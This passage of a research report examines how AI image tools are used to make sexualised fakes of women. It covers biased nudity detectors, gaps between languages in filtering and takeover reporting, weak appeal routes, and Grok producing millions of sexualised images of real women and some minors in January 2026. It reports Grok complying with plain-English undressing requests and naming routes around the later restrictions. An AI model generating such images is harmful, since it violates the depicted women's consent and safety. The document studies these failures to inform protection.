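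Fingerprint matching, which checks a picture against a list of known abuse images, catches a new fake only after somebody has reported it. Image generators also make each entry on the list less useful. A stolen intimate photograph is a single original, and matching systems usually recognise slightly altered copies of it, but a generator can make a different fake of the same woman in seconds. Each new fake has its own fingerprint, so she has to report it separately.

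Provenance marks, such as the C2PA record and SynthID watermark on OpenAI's images, can confirm that a particular company's tool made a picture. A missing mark proves nothing, because many tools add none and a screenshot usually loses the metadata.

*Deepfakes in the Global South* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with 49 journalists, lawyers, activists and other professionals in Sri Lanka, India and Bangladesh. The Bangladeshi participants wanted the law to require provenance labels. A label could help a woman prove that a picture is fake, but proof may not be enough. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (Sultana, Saha and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 15 women aged 18 to 45, found that people were likely to blame and judge the woman even when they knew the picture was fake.

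### How much of the language gap remains

An image check can greatly reduce the difference between languages. The made-up prompt filter described earlier caught 90% of harmful requests in English and 60% in Tamil. The table below shows the effect of adding an image check after that filter, using the lowest and highest miss rates from the test of difficult pictures.

| Share of harmful pictures that the image check misses | Harmful requests that succeed in English | Harmful requests that succeed in Tamil |
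|---|---|---|
| No image check | 10.0% | 40.0% |
| 4.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 36% | 3.6% | 14.4% |

The better image check cuts the gap in success rates between Tamil and English requests from 30 percentage points to about one, while the worse check leaves a gap of almost 11. A Tamil request is still four times as likely to succeed in every row, but that matters much less when both success rates are tiny.

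The calculation assumes that the image check misses the same share of pictures whatever the language of the request. This could be wrong if, for example, Tamil-speaking users mostly upload photographs of South Asian women and the detector works less well on them. A check that also uses the text of the request, like OpenAI's, could bring back some of the difference between languages.

Some apps undress the person in a photograph at the press of a button, so the user's language cannot affect the result. A prompt filter has no text to check, and a refusal that the model learned from written requests may never be triggered. That leaves only a check on the image, which the maker of a nudification app has no reason to install. *How Deepfakes Have Become a Safety Threat* (Anika K, 2026) cites a report from National Law University Delhi that lists cheap or free tools, including one called Nudify,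 among the reasons such images are easy to make. A woman in Chennai and a woman in Leeds are equally exposed to an app with no safeguards, so the forecast of worse protection for underserved languages does not apply to it.

### Which pictures detectors get wrong

Software that uses only pixels can still treat people unequally. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were almost always right about lighter-skinned men but wrong about darker-skinned women more than 30% of the time. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that the companies then reduced these gaps substantially, and credits the public audit. Detecting nudity is a different task, but the example shows that gaps between groups can be large even when no language is involved, and that publishing them can help.

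Leu and colleagues did a similar audit of three nudity detectors that researchers had used to filter training data or generated pictures. They ran the detectors on two collections of ordinary, harmless photographs of people, so every flag was a mistake. These are the results for the collection that caused more mistakes, about 11,000 photographs from the web.

| Detector | Women wrongly flagged | Men wrongly flagged | Lighter-skinned people wrongly flagged | Darker-skinned people wrongly flagged |
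|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained directly on images | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Small network on top of CLIP | 18.5% | 0.7% | 8.4% | 1.9% |
| Stable Diffusion's concept checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 5.2% | 1.6% |

The small network on top of CLIP, which has the same design as NVIDIA's, flagged nearly one in five harmless pictures of women. On 11,685 pictures with nobody in them, it made one mistake. Most of the women wrongly flagged by the three detectors were doing something ordinary, such as eating, playing sports or posing for a camera. Leu and colleagues mapped which parts of each picture most influenced the score and found that the CLIP-based detector relied heavily on women's faces. In one picture, it responded to a woman's face rather than to the man beside her, who was showing much more skin. To some extent, it had learned to detect women instead of nudity. A woman who tries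 to edit a picture of herself is therefore more likely than a man to be blocked by the software.

All three detectors flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people in both collections. Leu and colleagues advise caution because they had about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people. The 1.9% in the table comes from 20 mistakes in 1,048 pictures. The researchers also reported skin tone and gender separately, so if the lighter-skinned group contained more women, that could explain part of the difference.

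A detector that is less sensitive to darker skin would wrongly flag fewer images of darker-skinned women but also miss more fakes of them, so fewer wrongful flags do not necessarily mean better treatment. The guard models tested on hate speech showed a similar pattern in Hindi, making few false accusations because they recognised so little of the text. Leu and colleagues could not check for this because they measured only wrongful flags. Measuring misses would have required a reliable set of labelled nude pictures. They knew of none and had ethical concerns about downloading and keeping such material. Other outside researchers face the same obstacle, so the miss rate, which matters most to a woman in Kano, is the hardest figure to obtain.

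Running a detector on AI-generated pictures avoids some of these concerns, but the results are ambiguous. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) compared how often a detector flagged such pictures by race and gender. A high rate for one group could mean that the detector is biased or that the generator draws women in that group with fewer clothes. The second explanation is plausible given a Bloomberg finding, cited in the paper, that 20% of the captions for "Latina" in Stable Diffusion's training data included explicit terms.

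There is even less public evidence on dress and region. Leu and colleagues did not break down their results by either. Bare skin seemed to raise the scores of two of their detectors, so one might flag a sari that shows the midriff but not a suit, though that is a guess. None of these audits tested whether an age classifier is as accurate for girls in Nigeria or India as for girls in Britain. The three detectors are openly available models from 2024 or earlier, and those in today's commercial products may be much better.

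Tools that detect AI-made images may also work less well in some regions. Participants in the Indian workshop told Gamage and colleagues that such tools were not adapted to South Asian languages and visual contexts or not available at the scale they needed. The South Asia Deepfake Detection Challenge's *Deeptrace* project is collecting fakes and building tests from five countries in the region, including the low-quality and phone-edited media common there.

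### What counts as an intimate image

Even a perfect nudity detector would miss abusive images that contain no nudity. *Traces of Abuse* (2026), a study of how investigators handle image-based sexual abuse, limits the term to sexually explicit pictures and videos, and many rules and classifiers use a similar limit. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), which examines bias in image generation, calls NSFW content "inherently ambiguous and culturally contingent".

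Two cases that Sultana and colleagues recorded in Bangladesh fall on either side of that line. Riya (not her real name), a 23-year-old student, was active in several student organisations. Some of her peers put her face on sexually explicit pictures and shared them. She came under pressure to resign from all the organisations, and her mother told her to give up her studies. A good nudity detector might have stopped those pictures.

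Another woman had used an app with her boyfriend to make videos of the two of them kissing and hugging. After they separated and she married someone else, he sent the videos to her husband, and she was terrified that it would lead to a divorce. A nudity detector would have had no reason to block the videos, and a rule requiring consent would have allowed them because she had agreed to make them. They became abusive only when her former boyfriend sent them to her husband.

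Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common either experience is, and all the interviewees had some internet access, which many women in Bangladesh lack. But the picture that led to the killing described by Huang and colleagues also showed a woman beside her boyfriend. The students in Ghana and India who tested image models likewise complained about pictures that fitted none of the form's harm categories.

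The same problem appeared on X in January 2026, when Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*). WIRED reviewed 500 images that Grok generated between 6 and 9 January. Tenbarge reports that in about 5% of them, users had either removed a woman's religious or cultural clothing or added it, most often Indian saris or modest Islamic dress.

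In one case, an account with more than 180,000 followers had Grok edit an image to remove three women's headscarves and show the women in partly see-through dresses. The edited image has had more than 700,000 views. Many of the posts involving religious clothing were still online several days later. Tenbarge explains that such pictures are not always sexually explicit, which makes X and the people who request them less likely to face consequences.

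That user wrote in plain English, so a misunderstood request cannot explain why Grok complied, and closing a language gap in the filters would not have prevented the abuse. Some edits add clothing, which would tend to lower an image's score on a nudity detector. In 2024, an account called DignifAI gained more than 50,000 followers by using AI to put more clothes on people in photographs, often women, and remove their tattoos.

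Software could catch many of these edits without processing any language by comparing the upload with the finished picture. If the upload shows a headscarf and the finished picture doesn't, the edit removed it. Deciding when to block the change is difficult, since a woman might want to see her own photograph with a different hairstyle. A rule against all edits to photographs of real people would avoid that decision and protect women of every culture equally, but it would also block the harmless edits that millions of people want.

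Australian law already covers some of these cases. According to guidance from eSafety (2025), the country's online safety regulator, an intimate image can be one that shows, or appears to show, a person without religious or cultural attire they normally wear in public. The words "appears to show" should include fakes. The picture must also show the person in circumstances where an ordinary person would expect privacy, which might exclude a fake based on a photograph taken in the street. The definition lists nudity, underwear, undressing, bathing and sexual activity, but not a kiss or an embrace.

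Campaigners in the UK have asked for a similar change. In early 2024, the charity Changing Lives worked with the MP Jess Phillips on an amendment that would have covered pictures of a person without a hijab or niqab they normally wear (*Tackling intimate image abuse through policy and practice*). A year later, the Women and Equalities Committee's *Tackling non-consensual intimate image abuse* (2025) made the same case. The committee of MPs called such pictures "culturally intimate" and wanted the law to treat them as intimate images, according to Arab News' *Non-consensual possession of images of Muslim women without hijabs could become offense*.

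Platform rules are vaguer. The report from Delhi that K describes found that platforms had no separate policy for synthetic intimate images, only general rules on sexually exploitative content. Meta has a rule about women without veils, but it is part of a policy on coordinating harm rather than the company's nudity rules. Meta applies it only to escalated cases with additional context, so a front-line reviewer who receives a report about a removed headscarf cannot use it.

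Meta has also reworded its rule in a way that may make it less useful against AI fakes. In July 2023 the rule covered pictures that revealed a woman without her veil against her will and put her at risk. It now prohibits exposing an unveiled woman's identity and putting her at risk. A fake that removes a woman's headscarf seems to fit the old version well, but it fits the new one badly because her relatives and neighbours already know who she is.

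The Oversight Board's *Iranian Woman Confronted on Street* shows why no check on pixels alone could apply either version. The board, which reviews Meta's decisions about individual posts, considered an Instagram video of a man in Iran confronting a woman for not wearing a hijab. A government supporter appears to have shared the video first. The user then reposted it with a Persian caption praising the woman and saying she had been arrested.

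A filter that blocked pictures of women without headscarves would have removed the video in both places, although one person had apparently posted it to condemn her and the other to defend her. Only the words around it showed the difference. Meta's reviewers disagreed about a line in the caption, and then a team with expertise in the language mistook an angry figure of speech for a threat against the man and removed the post. Meta restored the video only after the board took up the case.

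## Reporting, escalation and appeal

If a colleague makes a fake image of the woman in Chennai and every filter misses it, her protection depends on a complaint. Somebody has to notice the picture, find the right form, explain what is wrong and get a company to act. Most of these steps depend on language, so the language gap that image checks can narrow may widen again.

Reporting often fails English speakers too. For *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 adults in the United States who had suffered image-based abuse. To report it, they had to go back to the abusive pictures and fit what had happened into narrow categories. Platforms often denied that the complaint was legitimate or stopped responding, and many interviewees left sites they had relied on for company and support. The 19 YouTube creators interviewed about harassment for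 *The Report Button is Just for Decoration* (Zhong, Nair and colleagues, 2026) did not find the report feature useful either. When the American influencer Ashley St. Clair reported sexualised images that Grok had made of her, X removed some and replied that others broke no rule, according to *Grok Still Allows Undressing of Women, Despite New Geo-based Restrictions*, an article by the US campaign group NCOSE.

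These accounts come from people who had suffered abuse or harassment, and they don't show how often reports succeed. They do mean that any comparison between languages should take into account that the service in English is itself poor.

### Finding out, and finding the form

A woman can't report a picture she doesn't know about. An Instagram account called Babydoll Archi reached 1.4 million followers with pictures and videos of an invented woman who had the face of a real homemaker in a small town in Assam, in north-east India. Pulitzer Center's *Desi Faces, Foreign Servers* (2026), an investigation by the news site Decode and the research group Tattle, reports that police arrested the homemaker's former boyfriend in July 2025. According to the police, he began posting altered images of her in 2018–19, at first out of suspicion and revenge, and made about a million rupees from subscriptions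 in the seven months before his arrest. His trial had not begun by June 2026, and his father says his son was framed.

The woman learned of the account when news outlets covered the character as if she were real. An officer on the case said her family would not have gone to the police without that coverage. Police raided the man's home nine days after the family complained, and Meta helped them trace him through the phone number and internet address linked to the account.

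A YouTube channel for the same character stayed up for another ten months. YouTube removed it for repeatedly breaking its rules on nudity and sexual content after Decode wrote to the company, ten days before publishing its story. Applying those rules did not require reading Assamese or Hindi, so a lack of attention explains the delay better than a lack of language skills. A woman in Leeds could have missed such a channel just as easily. The Instagram pictures were suggestive rather than explicit, so the main problem with them was that the woman they depicted had never agreed to any of it.

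Once the woman in Chennai knows about a picture, the usual advice is to report it first to the platform where it appears, as in *How To Report & Remove Non-Consensual Intimate Images (NCII) Online*, a guide from RAINN, an American organisation that supports survivors of sexual violence. On a large network, reporting starts with a menu. Facebook offers its menus in Tamil, so she can probably find the report button. Choosing a category may be harder, especially if the picture shows her in an embrace and the closest option is for nudity.

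Someone acting for a victim of image abuse may have nowhere to write. This came up in workshops that Gamage and colleagues held in 2025 with 15 people in Sri Lanka, 22 in India and 12 in Bangladesh. Each was an online session of about three hours, with at least one facilitator fluent in a main local language. Participants judged real and fake media, described cases from their own lives or work, and worked through an invented crisis. In Bangladesh, the crisis was a sexualised fake of a woman journalist spreading on Telegram and Facebook. Participants discussed what would happen after she went to the police, a lawyer and a civil society organisation.

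A Bangladeshi lawyer told the group that there was no platform contact to receive takedown complaints, which made it impossible to start the process. Facebook has report buttons in Bangladesh, so the lawyer presumably meant a person or office that would accept a request on a client's behalf. Bangladesh also had no legislation on AI-generated content or image-based abuse at the time. Feminist organisations there had built support networks that offered legal referrals and practical advice through encrypted channels, which participants considered safer than formal reporting.

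### From the report to a decision

Software usually checks a report first. If the picture shows nudity, a classifier may be able to act on it without reading the complaint, so the complainant's language should matter least at this step. Mistakes still happen. In late 2023, a network of anonymous accounts in Karnataka, in southern India, was posting large numbers of AI-made nude images of women and teenagers on Instagram. When Meri Trustline, an Indian helpline, first contacted Instagram about it, Instagram replied that the content did not break its rules. The network had hidden the images inside ordinary videos, so the person or software that checked the report may never have seen them.

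Similarly, an Indian fact-checker sent a platform forensic evidence that election material was synthetic and received automated rejections citing insufficient evidence. Neither case shows that the language of the report caused the refusal.

The best-known finding from the workshops comes from the Sri Lankan session, where a technologist showed the group manipulated political content in Sinhala that had stayed online for weeks despite several reports, while similar content in English had gone within hours. The technologist chose the examples, and nobody counted how many Sinhala and English posts people had reported, so the demonstration gives no removal rate for either language. The paper describes the English content as only "superficially similar". The posts may have differed in how many people reported them or how fast they spread, both of which can affect how soon a platform looks. The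 demonstration also included no intimate images. A platform might deal with a nude fake in Sinhala much faster, because the picture alone would break its rules.

Gamage and colleagues' results describe the contrast with English only for Sri Lanka, but in their discussion they attribute it to participants in all three workshops. The paper appeared in the Journal of Online Trust and Safety's *Special Issue on Digital Intersectionality and Marginalization in the Majority World* (2026). In their summary of the issue, the editors go a little further and credit the paper with documenting that fakes in South Asian languages persist while platforms remove the English equivalents. The demonstration is a good reason to run a proper test, with matched posts in both languages, equal numbers of reports and a record of how long each post stays up.

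When the reporting form fails, people who know somebody at the company use that contact instead. Sri Lankan participants described relying on journalists' networks and civil society groups, which used personal contacts to bring the worst cases to platform safety teams. Meri Trustline does something similar in India. In April 2025 a woman from Assam uploaded her photograph to a loan app, and the people behind it threatened her with AI-made nudes and then sent one to her contacts. She tried the government's cybercrime helpline before her case was escalated to WhatsApp. The company then confirmed that it had acted, and the calls stopped.

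Relying on personal contacts favours people in big cities who have a profession and, very likely, good English. Most of the workshop participants fit that description. Gamage and colleagues acknowledge that rural users and people with little digital experience appear in the study only through what others said about them. If lawyers and fact-checkers couldn't get an answer, a woman in a village who speaks only Sinhala probably has less chance of getting one.

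Reports that software can't settle go to a reviewer, who may have to read what the person who filed the report wrote about the image. *Our Content Should Be Treated Differently* (Thakur, 2026) gives the most detailed account of this step, focusing on Quechua. It draws on 15 interviews, mostly in Spanish, with creators, moderators, platform staff, academics and language activists. Interviewees said that the regional firms platforms use for moderation did not hire enough staff fluent in Quechua or other Indigenous languages.

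The company also asked those firms' moderators to adapt its policies to Quechua, after writing them in English and translating them into Spanish. One interviewee said there were up to 18 separate Spanish policies. If Quechua had no word for a Spanish term, a moderator had to write a report explaining why a different expression was the same kind of violation. One moderator said that hate in Indigenous languages is expressed through whole phrases or concepts, while the company looked for single words. A woman who reports sexual insults in Quechua therefore depends on someone having already argued that they break the rules.

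Women seem to report sexual content and harassment more often than men. In a survey of 161 Quechua speakers who often use social media, 86 answers described what the respondent had reported to a platform. Sexual content or harassment came up in 27.5% of the women's answers and 4.5% of the men's. The respondents were volunteers and at least 85% had a university degree, so the figures may not hold for Quechua speakers in general.

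Thakur also tried to measure the abuse itself by running a classifier on 28,625 comments under videos by six well-known Quechua women creators. It flagged 15.3% of them, but that figure needs a good deal of caution. The classifier was trained on English and Spanish posts and matched human labels only 69% of the time in validation, and about 30% of the comments were wholly or mostly in Quechua. When Thakur counted only confident results on comments in Spanish and English, the share fell to 5.9%. Most comments in the largest category, misogynistic threats, asked where the woman lived or was at the moment, which can be frightening from a stranger but can also be a fan's question.

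One creator said that platforms already control abusive words in Spanish and English but not in Quechua. The comment dataset can't confirm this because it excludes everything the platforms had removed, and the classifier is unreliable in Quechua. Interviewees also said that much of the abuse was in Spanish, which most moderators in the region can read, and that it still stayed up, so a shortage of Quechua-speaking moderators can only be part of the explanation.

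Thakur's study covers comments, not AI images. But a Quechua speaker who reported a fake nude and had to explain who was in it would be writing to the same few reviewers, who would apply the same twice-translated rules.

### Copies elsewhere

A successful report removes the picture from one place. In August 2025, while the man accused in the Babydoll Archi case was still in custody, a Telegram channel that used the woman's real name and face shared seven links to explicit videos. The accounts in Karnataka came back under slightly different names after each removal.

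She would have to find each copy, work out who runs the site and complain again. In the United States, legal experts often recommend a copyright claim, according to Qiwei and colleagues, because US law gives copyright owners a direct way to demand removal. This suits a woman who took the original photograph herself but may not help if a friend took it. A Tamil speaker would probably also have to write the claim in English or find someone to do so.

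Members of the European Parliament ought to be better placed than almost anybody to get abusive images of themselves removed, because they are prominent, have staff and live under some of the strictest internet laws in the world. For *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), researchers used Google to look for the names of all 720 members on 200 websites known for sexualised fakes, leaked celebrity pictures or covert photographs of women. They looked only at the search results and downloaded no pictures. They linked 50 members to such material, 46 of them women.

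| What the search found under a member's name | Members |
|---|---|
| Manipulated sexual images, still online | 8 |
| A page showing the member's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudification tool | 22 |
| Another active page about the member, source pictures, or a request for fakes | 11 |
| A search result whose content has gone or may never have existed | 37 |
| A search result for a site that has since been taken down, for example after a seizure | 26 |

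A member can appear in more than one row. The report's headline finding is that one in six women in the Parliament are "depicted in or associated with" sexualised fakes, but most of them are counted for association. Eight members, all women, had fakes of them online when the search was done. Twenty-two members appear on pages that pair a portrait with a nudification tool. There may be no fakes of them yet, but the pages invite visitors to make them.

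European law did not protect them, for reasons that have little to do with language. The strongest duties in the Digital Services Act apply only to very large platforms and search engines, while the sites in the audit are small and often outside the EU. Shultz and colleagues argue that the fakes also break the EU's data protection law, which bans processing this kind of personal data without a legal basis. But enforcement depends largely on victims noticing and complaining, and the right to have data erased covers only one person and one web address at a time. Nearly four months after authorities seized a site called CFAKE, Google was still returning results from it for ten members.

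This evidence weakens a forecast based on language alone. Politicians who speak well-served languages had no effective way to deal with an anonymous site abroad, and a Tamil-speaking reviewer at Instagram would not have helped them or the woman in Chennai with that site. The audit shows that status and law are not enough, but it did not compare languages or include a group from outside Europe, so it can't show whether a member of the Tamil Nadu assembly would fare worse.

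South Korea has a government centre that gets copies taken down so that victims don't have to do it themselves. The National Center for Digital Sexual Crime Response was founded in 2018, a year of mass protests against hidden cameras. In 2025 it removed 318,000 videos and photos for 10,600 people, three quarters of them women and girls, according to *South Korea’s women web sleuths fight AI deepfake porn* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times. That is an average of 30 items per person, and the total includes hidden-camera footage and real intimate pictures as well as AI fakes. Of the centre's 46 staff, 23 search the web and send deletion requests backed by threats of legal action. If they handled the whole total, each removed about 55 items every working day, which would be very hard without the centre's own search software.

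The headquarters and 17 regional hubs also provide counselling and legal advice and collect evidence for prosecutions. A 33-year-old member of the military, surnamed Kim, told AFP that the centre had helped pay for a trauma diagnosis she needed as court evidence. She said she could not have gone through the legal process alone.

A victim explains what happened once, in Korean, and the centre's specialists deal with the sites, including foreign ones, in whatever language those use. The specialists can't reach encrypted apps, where the people who attacked Ms Kim shared the fakes. AFP reports how many items were removed but not how many requests sites refused, so its figures don't give a success rate. South Korea is also a rich country whose one main language has plenty of digital text. An Indian version would need staff who speak Tamil, Hindi, Bengali, Assamese and many other languages.

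India's present system offers much less. The Pulitzer Center investigation reports that police opened a formal case for only 2.43% of cybercrime complaints in 2024. When asked how many complaints they had received about AI-made intimate images, three central government bodies each said they had no information.

### Appealing a refusal

If the platform decides to leave the picture up, she can ask it to look again. Beyond that, her options depend on the country and the platform.

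People in the EU can take a dispute to an independent body certified under the Digital Services Act. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes the work of one such body between April 2025 and March 2026. The centre is free to use and covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest, but not X. The disputed post can be in most languages spoken in the EU, but complainants have to fill in the form in Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Polish or Spanish.

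Some people filed disputes even though the form was in a foreign language. Lithuania, Cyprus and Slovakia were among the five countries with the most eligible disputes per head, though none of their main national languages is on the list. Some of those disputes came from organisations with staff to write them, such as the Slovak group digiQ, which submitted disputes over many posts attacking Roma, Muslims, Jews, migrants and LGBTQ people. A private person who speaks only Slovak would find it harder to file one.

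The centre's reviewers saw the disputed content in about 2,900 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. The disagreement rate was 70% for posts that platforms had left up after someone reported them as hate speech, and 84% for digiQ's cases. Most of digiQ's cases were Slovak posts that the platforms' automated filters had missed or that the platforms had never assessed. The high rate fits the idea that moderation is weaker in smaller languages, but digiQ chose which posts to submit, and a group that picks clear cases will win more often. Posts submitted by a Polish organisation, nearly all in Polish, had a rate of 64%, below the average for hate speech.

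This appeal is of limited use to victims of sexualised fakes, whatever their language. The centre judges whether a platform followed its own rules. It does not handle complaints about illegal content or impersonation, and a fake may count as either. Its decisions took 65 days on average, while some countries now give platforms two days or less to remove an intimate image. Platforms don't have to follow the decisions. The centre sent them more than 1,000 on cases from digiQ, the Polish group and a Belgian one, and knows of only a handful that they carried out. It reviewed only 18 cases in which a platform had left up alleged nudity or sexual activity, and found against the platform in 11.

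Meta's Oversight Board takes cases from anywhere in the world, and its decisions on individual posts bind the company. Its decisions are the best evidence that language may not matter at the last stage of appeal. In *Platform Oversight in Practice*, Chala (2026) analysed 147 cases that the board published between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 72 received a full review and a clear decision for or against Meta. The board overturned Meta in 64% of the English cases and 73% of the non-English cases. That difference could easily be due to chance, and region made no significant difference either.

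With so few cases, chance could also hide a real difference. By a rough calculation, the overturn rate for other languages could be anywhere from 13 percentage points below the English rate to 30 points above it. The language labels are even less reliable. Chala could not determine the language in 75 of the 147 cases and counted them all as English, so only 18 of the 93 cases in the English group were definitely in English. He estimates from the countries involved that about 71% of all the cases included another language. He reports that other ways of sorting the unknown cases gave the same result, but any such comparison depends on guessing the language of roughly half the cases.

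When the board asks Meta about a decision, Meta sometimes reverses it immediately, and the board publishes a short summary instead of holding a full review. This happened in 49% of the English cases and 28% of the others. Meta may recognise its mistakes in English more easily, in which case English speakers get corrections sooner. Or the board may pick non-English cases for full review because they raise harder questions. Part of the gap could also come from how cases were sorted by language, because if short summaries name the language less often than full decisions do, more of them are counted as English by default.

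An even result at the board is also weak evidence about the moderation before it. The board overturns Meta when it finds that Meta made a mistake, and it chooses only a tiny share of the appeals it receives. More than two thirds of appeals in 2021 came from richer regions, mainly North America and Europe, yet over half of Chala's cases concern the Global South, so the board evidently seeks out such cases. A woman in Colombo whose complaint never got past an automated queue doesn't appear in the data, and few of the cases involve her problem. Only six fell under Meta's policies on adult nudity or the sexual exploitation of adults, compared with 28 on hate speech.

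### Complaining to the company whose AI made the picture

All of these routes lead to the companies that spread the picture. The woman in Chennai may also want to complain to the company whose AI tool made it, but she may not be able to identify that company from a forwarded screenshot.

xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* explains how to report an image made with Grok, in the app or on a computer. The user opens the Grok chat, the image in the Grok Imagine dashboard or a public link, and chooses non-consensual intimate content from a menu. This works well for someone who comes across a shared link. The chat and the dashboard normally belong to the person who made the picture, so the woman in it can report it this way only if that person has published a link and she has found it.

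Google has a complaint form for people whose likeness another user has generated or altered with the Gemini app without their consent. As Google describes it, the victim doesn't have to be in a particular country or have seen the original chat. The form can't be used to request the image's removal. A separate form covers removal of intimate images from Search, Drive, Photos and other Google services, but not from Telegram. Someone else may file the removal request on the victim's behalf, so a sister or helpline worker who writes English can do it for a victim who doesn't.

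X, which belongs to the same company as Grok, offers another way to request the removal of pictures on its own network. X's *US Take It Down Act* describes this process, which covers both real and AI-made images, was set up under an American law and is separate from X's global policy.

A complaint to the company whose AI tool made a picture can be useful even though the company can't recall the copies. It may have records of who made the picture, and it can close that person's account. The Assam police relied on records of this kind. Meta's data led them to a suspect, but Linktree, which hosted a page directing followers to paid content, gave them nothing. An officer said they could not prove that the page belonged to the suspect without Linktree's help. According to the investigation, the suspect had also subscribed to three AI image services, though not all of the tools he used produced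 explicit pictures.

Many tools have nobody to complain to. Most of the Telegram nudification bots that Decode and Tattle examined used the same software on a server in Europe. One advertised that users could clone it, so new bots can replace those Telegram removes. Better complaint forms, whether in English or Tamil, would make no difference for pictures made this way.

It is hard to tell which languages AI companies can handle complaints in. Google translates many of its help pages, but a Tamil page doesn't guarantee that someone who reads Tamil will see the complaint. The EU's figures on reviewers don't cover image generators. A lack of reviewers who read the language may not matter much for an obvious nude fake, since machine translation should manage a plain sentence saying that the woman shown never agreed to it. But if the picture shows her beside a man she has never met, nothing in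 it looks wrong, and the reviewer must rely entirely on her explanation.

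## Grok in January 2026: protection by jurisdiction

Around New Year 2026, anyone who saw the Chennai woman's photograph on X could have asked Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would probably have posted the result as a public reply. The chatbot has its own X account, which users mention in a post to ask a question or request a change to a picture. Most other image generators give the picture only to the user, who decides whether to share it.

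### Three million images in 11 days

In August 2025 xAI added a "spicy mode" for adult content, including full nudity, to Grok's own website. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European research group, reports that X users also began asking the Grok account to undress people in photographs, increasingly often during December. On 28 December the account posted an apology for sexualised images it had made of two girls aged between 12 and 16. The next day, according to The Independent, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs.

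On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger and colleagues found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

The best-known estimate, 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk has sued. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* explains the method. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. An OpenAI model scored how likely each image was to be sexualised, look like a photograph and show a minor. Staff then manually checked the images it flagged as likely to show a child.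 The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the model labelled 12,995 of the 20,000 as sexualised. That is 65%, which implies about 3 million across all 4.6 million images.

With a sample that large, chance could move the total by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate of 23,000 images of children comes from only 101 images, so chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. Labelling errors could matter more. If the model had wrongly labelled 5% of the sample as sexualised, the total would be 230,000 too high.

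CCDH also used a broad definition, which covered people in underwear or swimwear as well as sexual poses, so a picture of an invented woman on a beach could count. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the group did not analyse the prompts or original photographs, or determine whether anyone had consented. The number of the 3 million sexualised pictures made without consent is therefore unknown. It was probably large, since AI Forensics found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok in its sample were replies to other people's posts.

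Two other counts used different definitions and periods.

| Who counted | Images examined | Period | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |

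### Failure in plain English

Grok interpreted these requests correctly. AI Forensics stresses that users got the images with simple prompts and without having to bypass any safeguard. *Grok’d*, a rapid analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), collected 1,625 abusive requests from a single hour on 7 January. The requests were highly repetitive, and the examples in the report are short commands in ordinary English.

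By most measures, including number of reviewers, X serves English better than any other language. English-speaking women whose harassers wrote in English still had very little protection. Good service in English therefore does not guarantee that a company will protect anyone from its image generator. A Tamil filter as good as the English one would have offered little protection on Grok that week.

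Staffing may be part of the explanation. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that the Grok team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users, or about 28 million or more per team member. Facebook's four Burmese reviewers in 2015 had 1.8 million users each. A safety team designs protections and does not read every post, so its job differs from a reviewer's, but neglect on this scale is evidently not limited to small languages.

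Several US states argue that the weakness was deliberate. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under consumer protection law on 23 November 2026 (Rankin, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, Associated Press, 2026). Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users for a product that lagged behind its rivals. SpaceXSI, the AI subsidiary of SpaceX, replied that it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. On 1 December, New Mexico sued Musk himself as well as his companies, alleging that they ignored warnings from staff (MadRobot, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*, 2026).

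The courts have not ruled on these claims, but the company's account is hard to reconcile with the dates. X introduced the photo-altering feature a day after the Grok account apologised for sexualised images of children, and did not limit it until 8 or 9 January.

### What the restrictions changed

X first limited image requests through the Grok account to paying users. Verified users' share of the images in AI Forensics' data then rose from 22% to virtually all. AI Forensics says X "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". xAI said the limit would help it hold people who broke the law accountable. CIR sees some merit in that, because billing details make users easier to trace and to keep out after a ban, but says payment is no substitute for safeguards.

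On 14 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying users. The extent of the change depended on how users accessed Grok.

| Route to Grok | What X or xAI announced | What others found |
|---|---|---|
| Public request to the Grok account | Paying users only, then no real people in revealing clothing | Minimal attire in under 10% of images on 13–14 January |
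| "Edit image" button on X | Paying users only | Still open to free users on 15 January |
| Grok's own website and app | Account restrictions did not apply | Still making sexualised images on 20 January |

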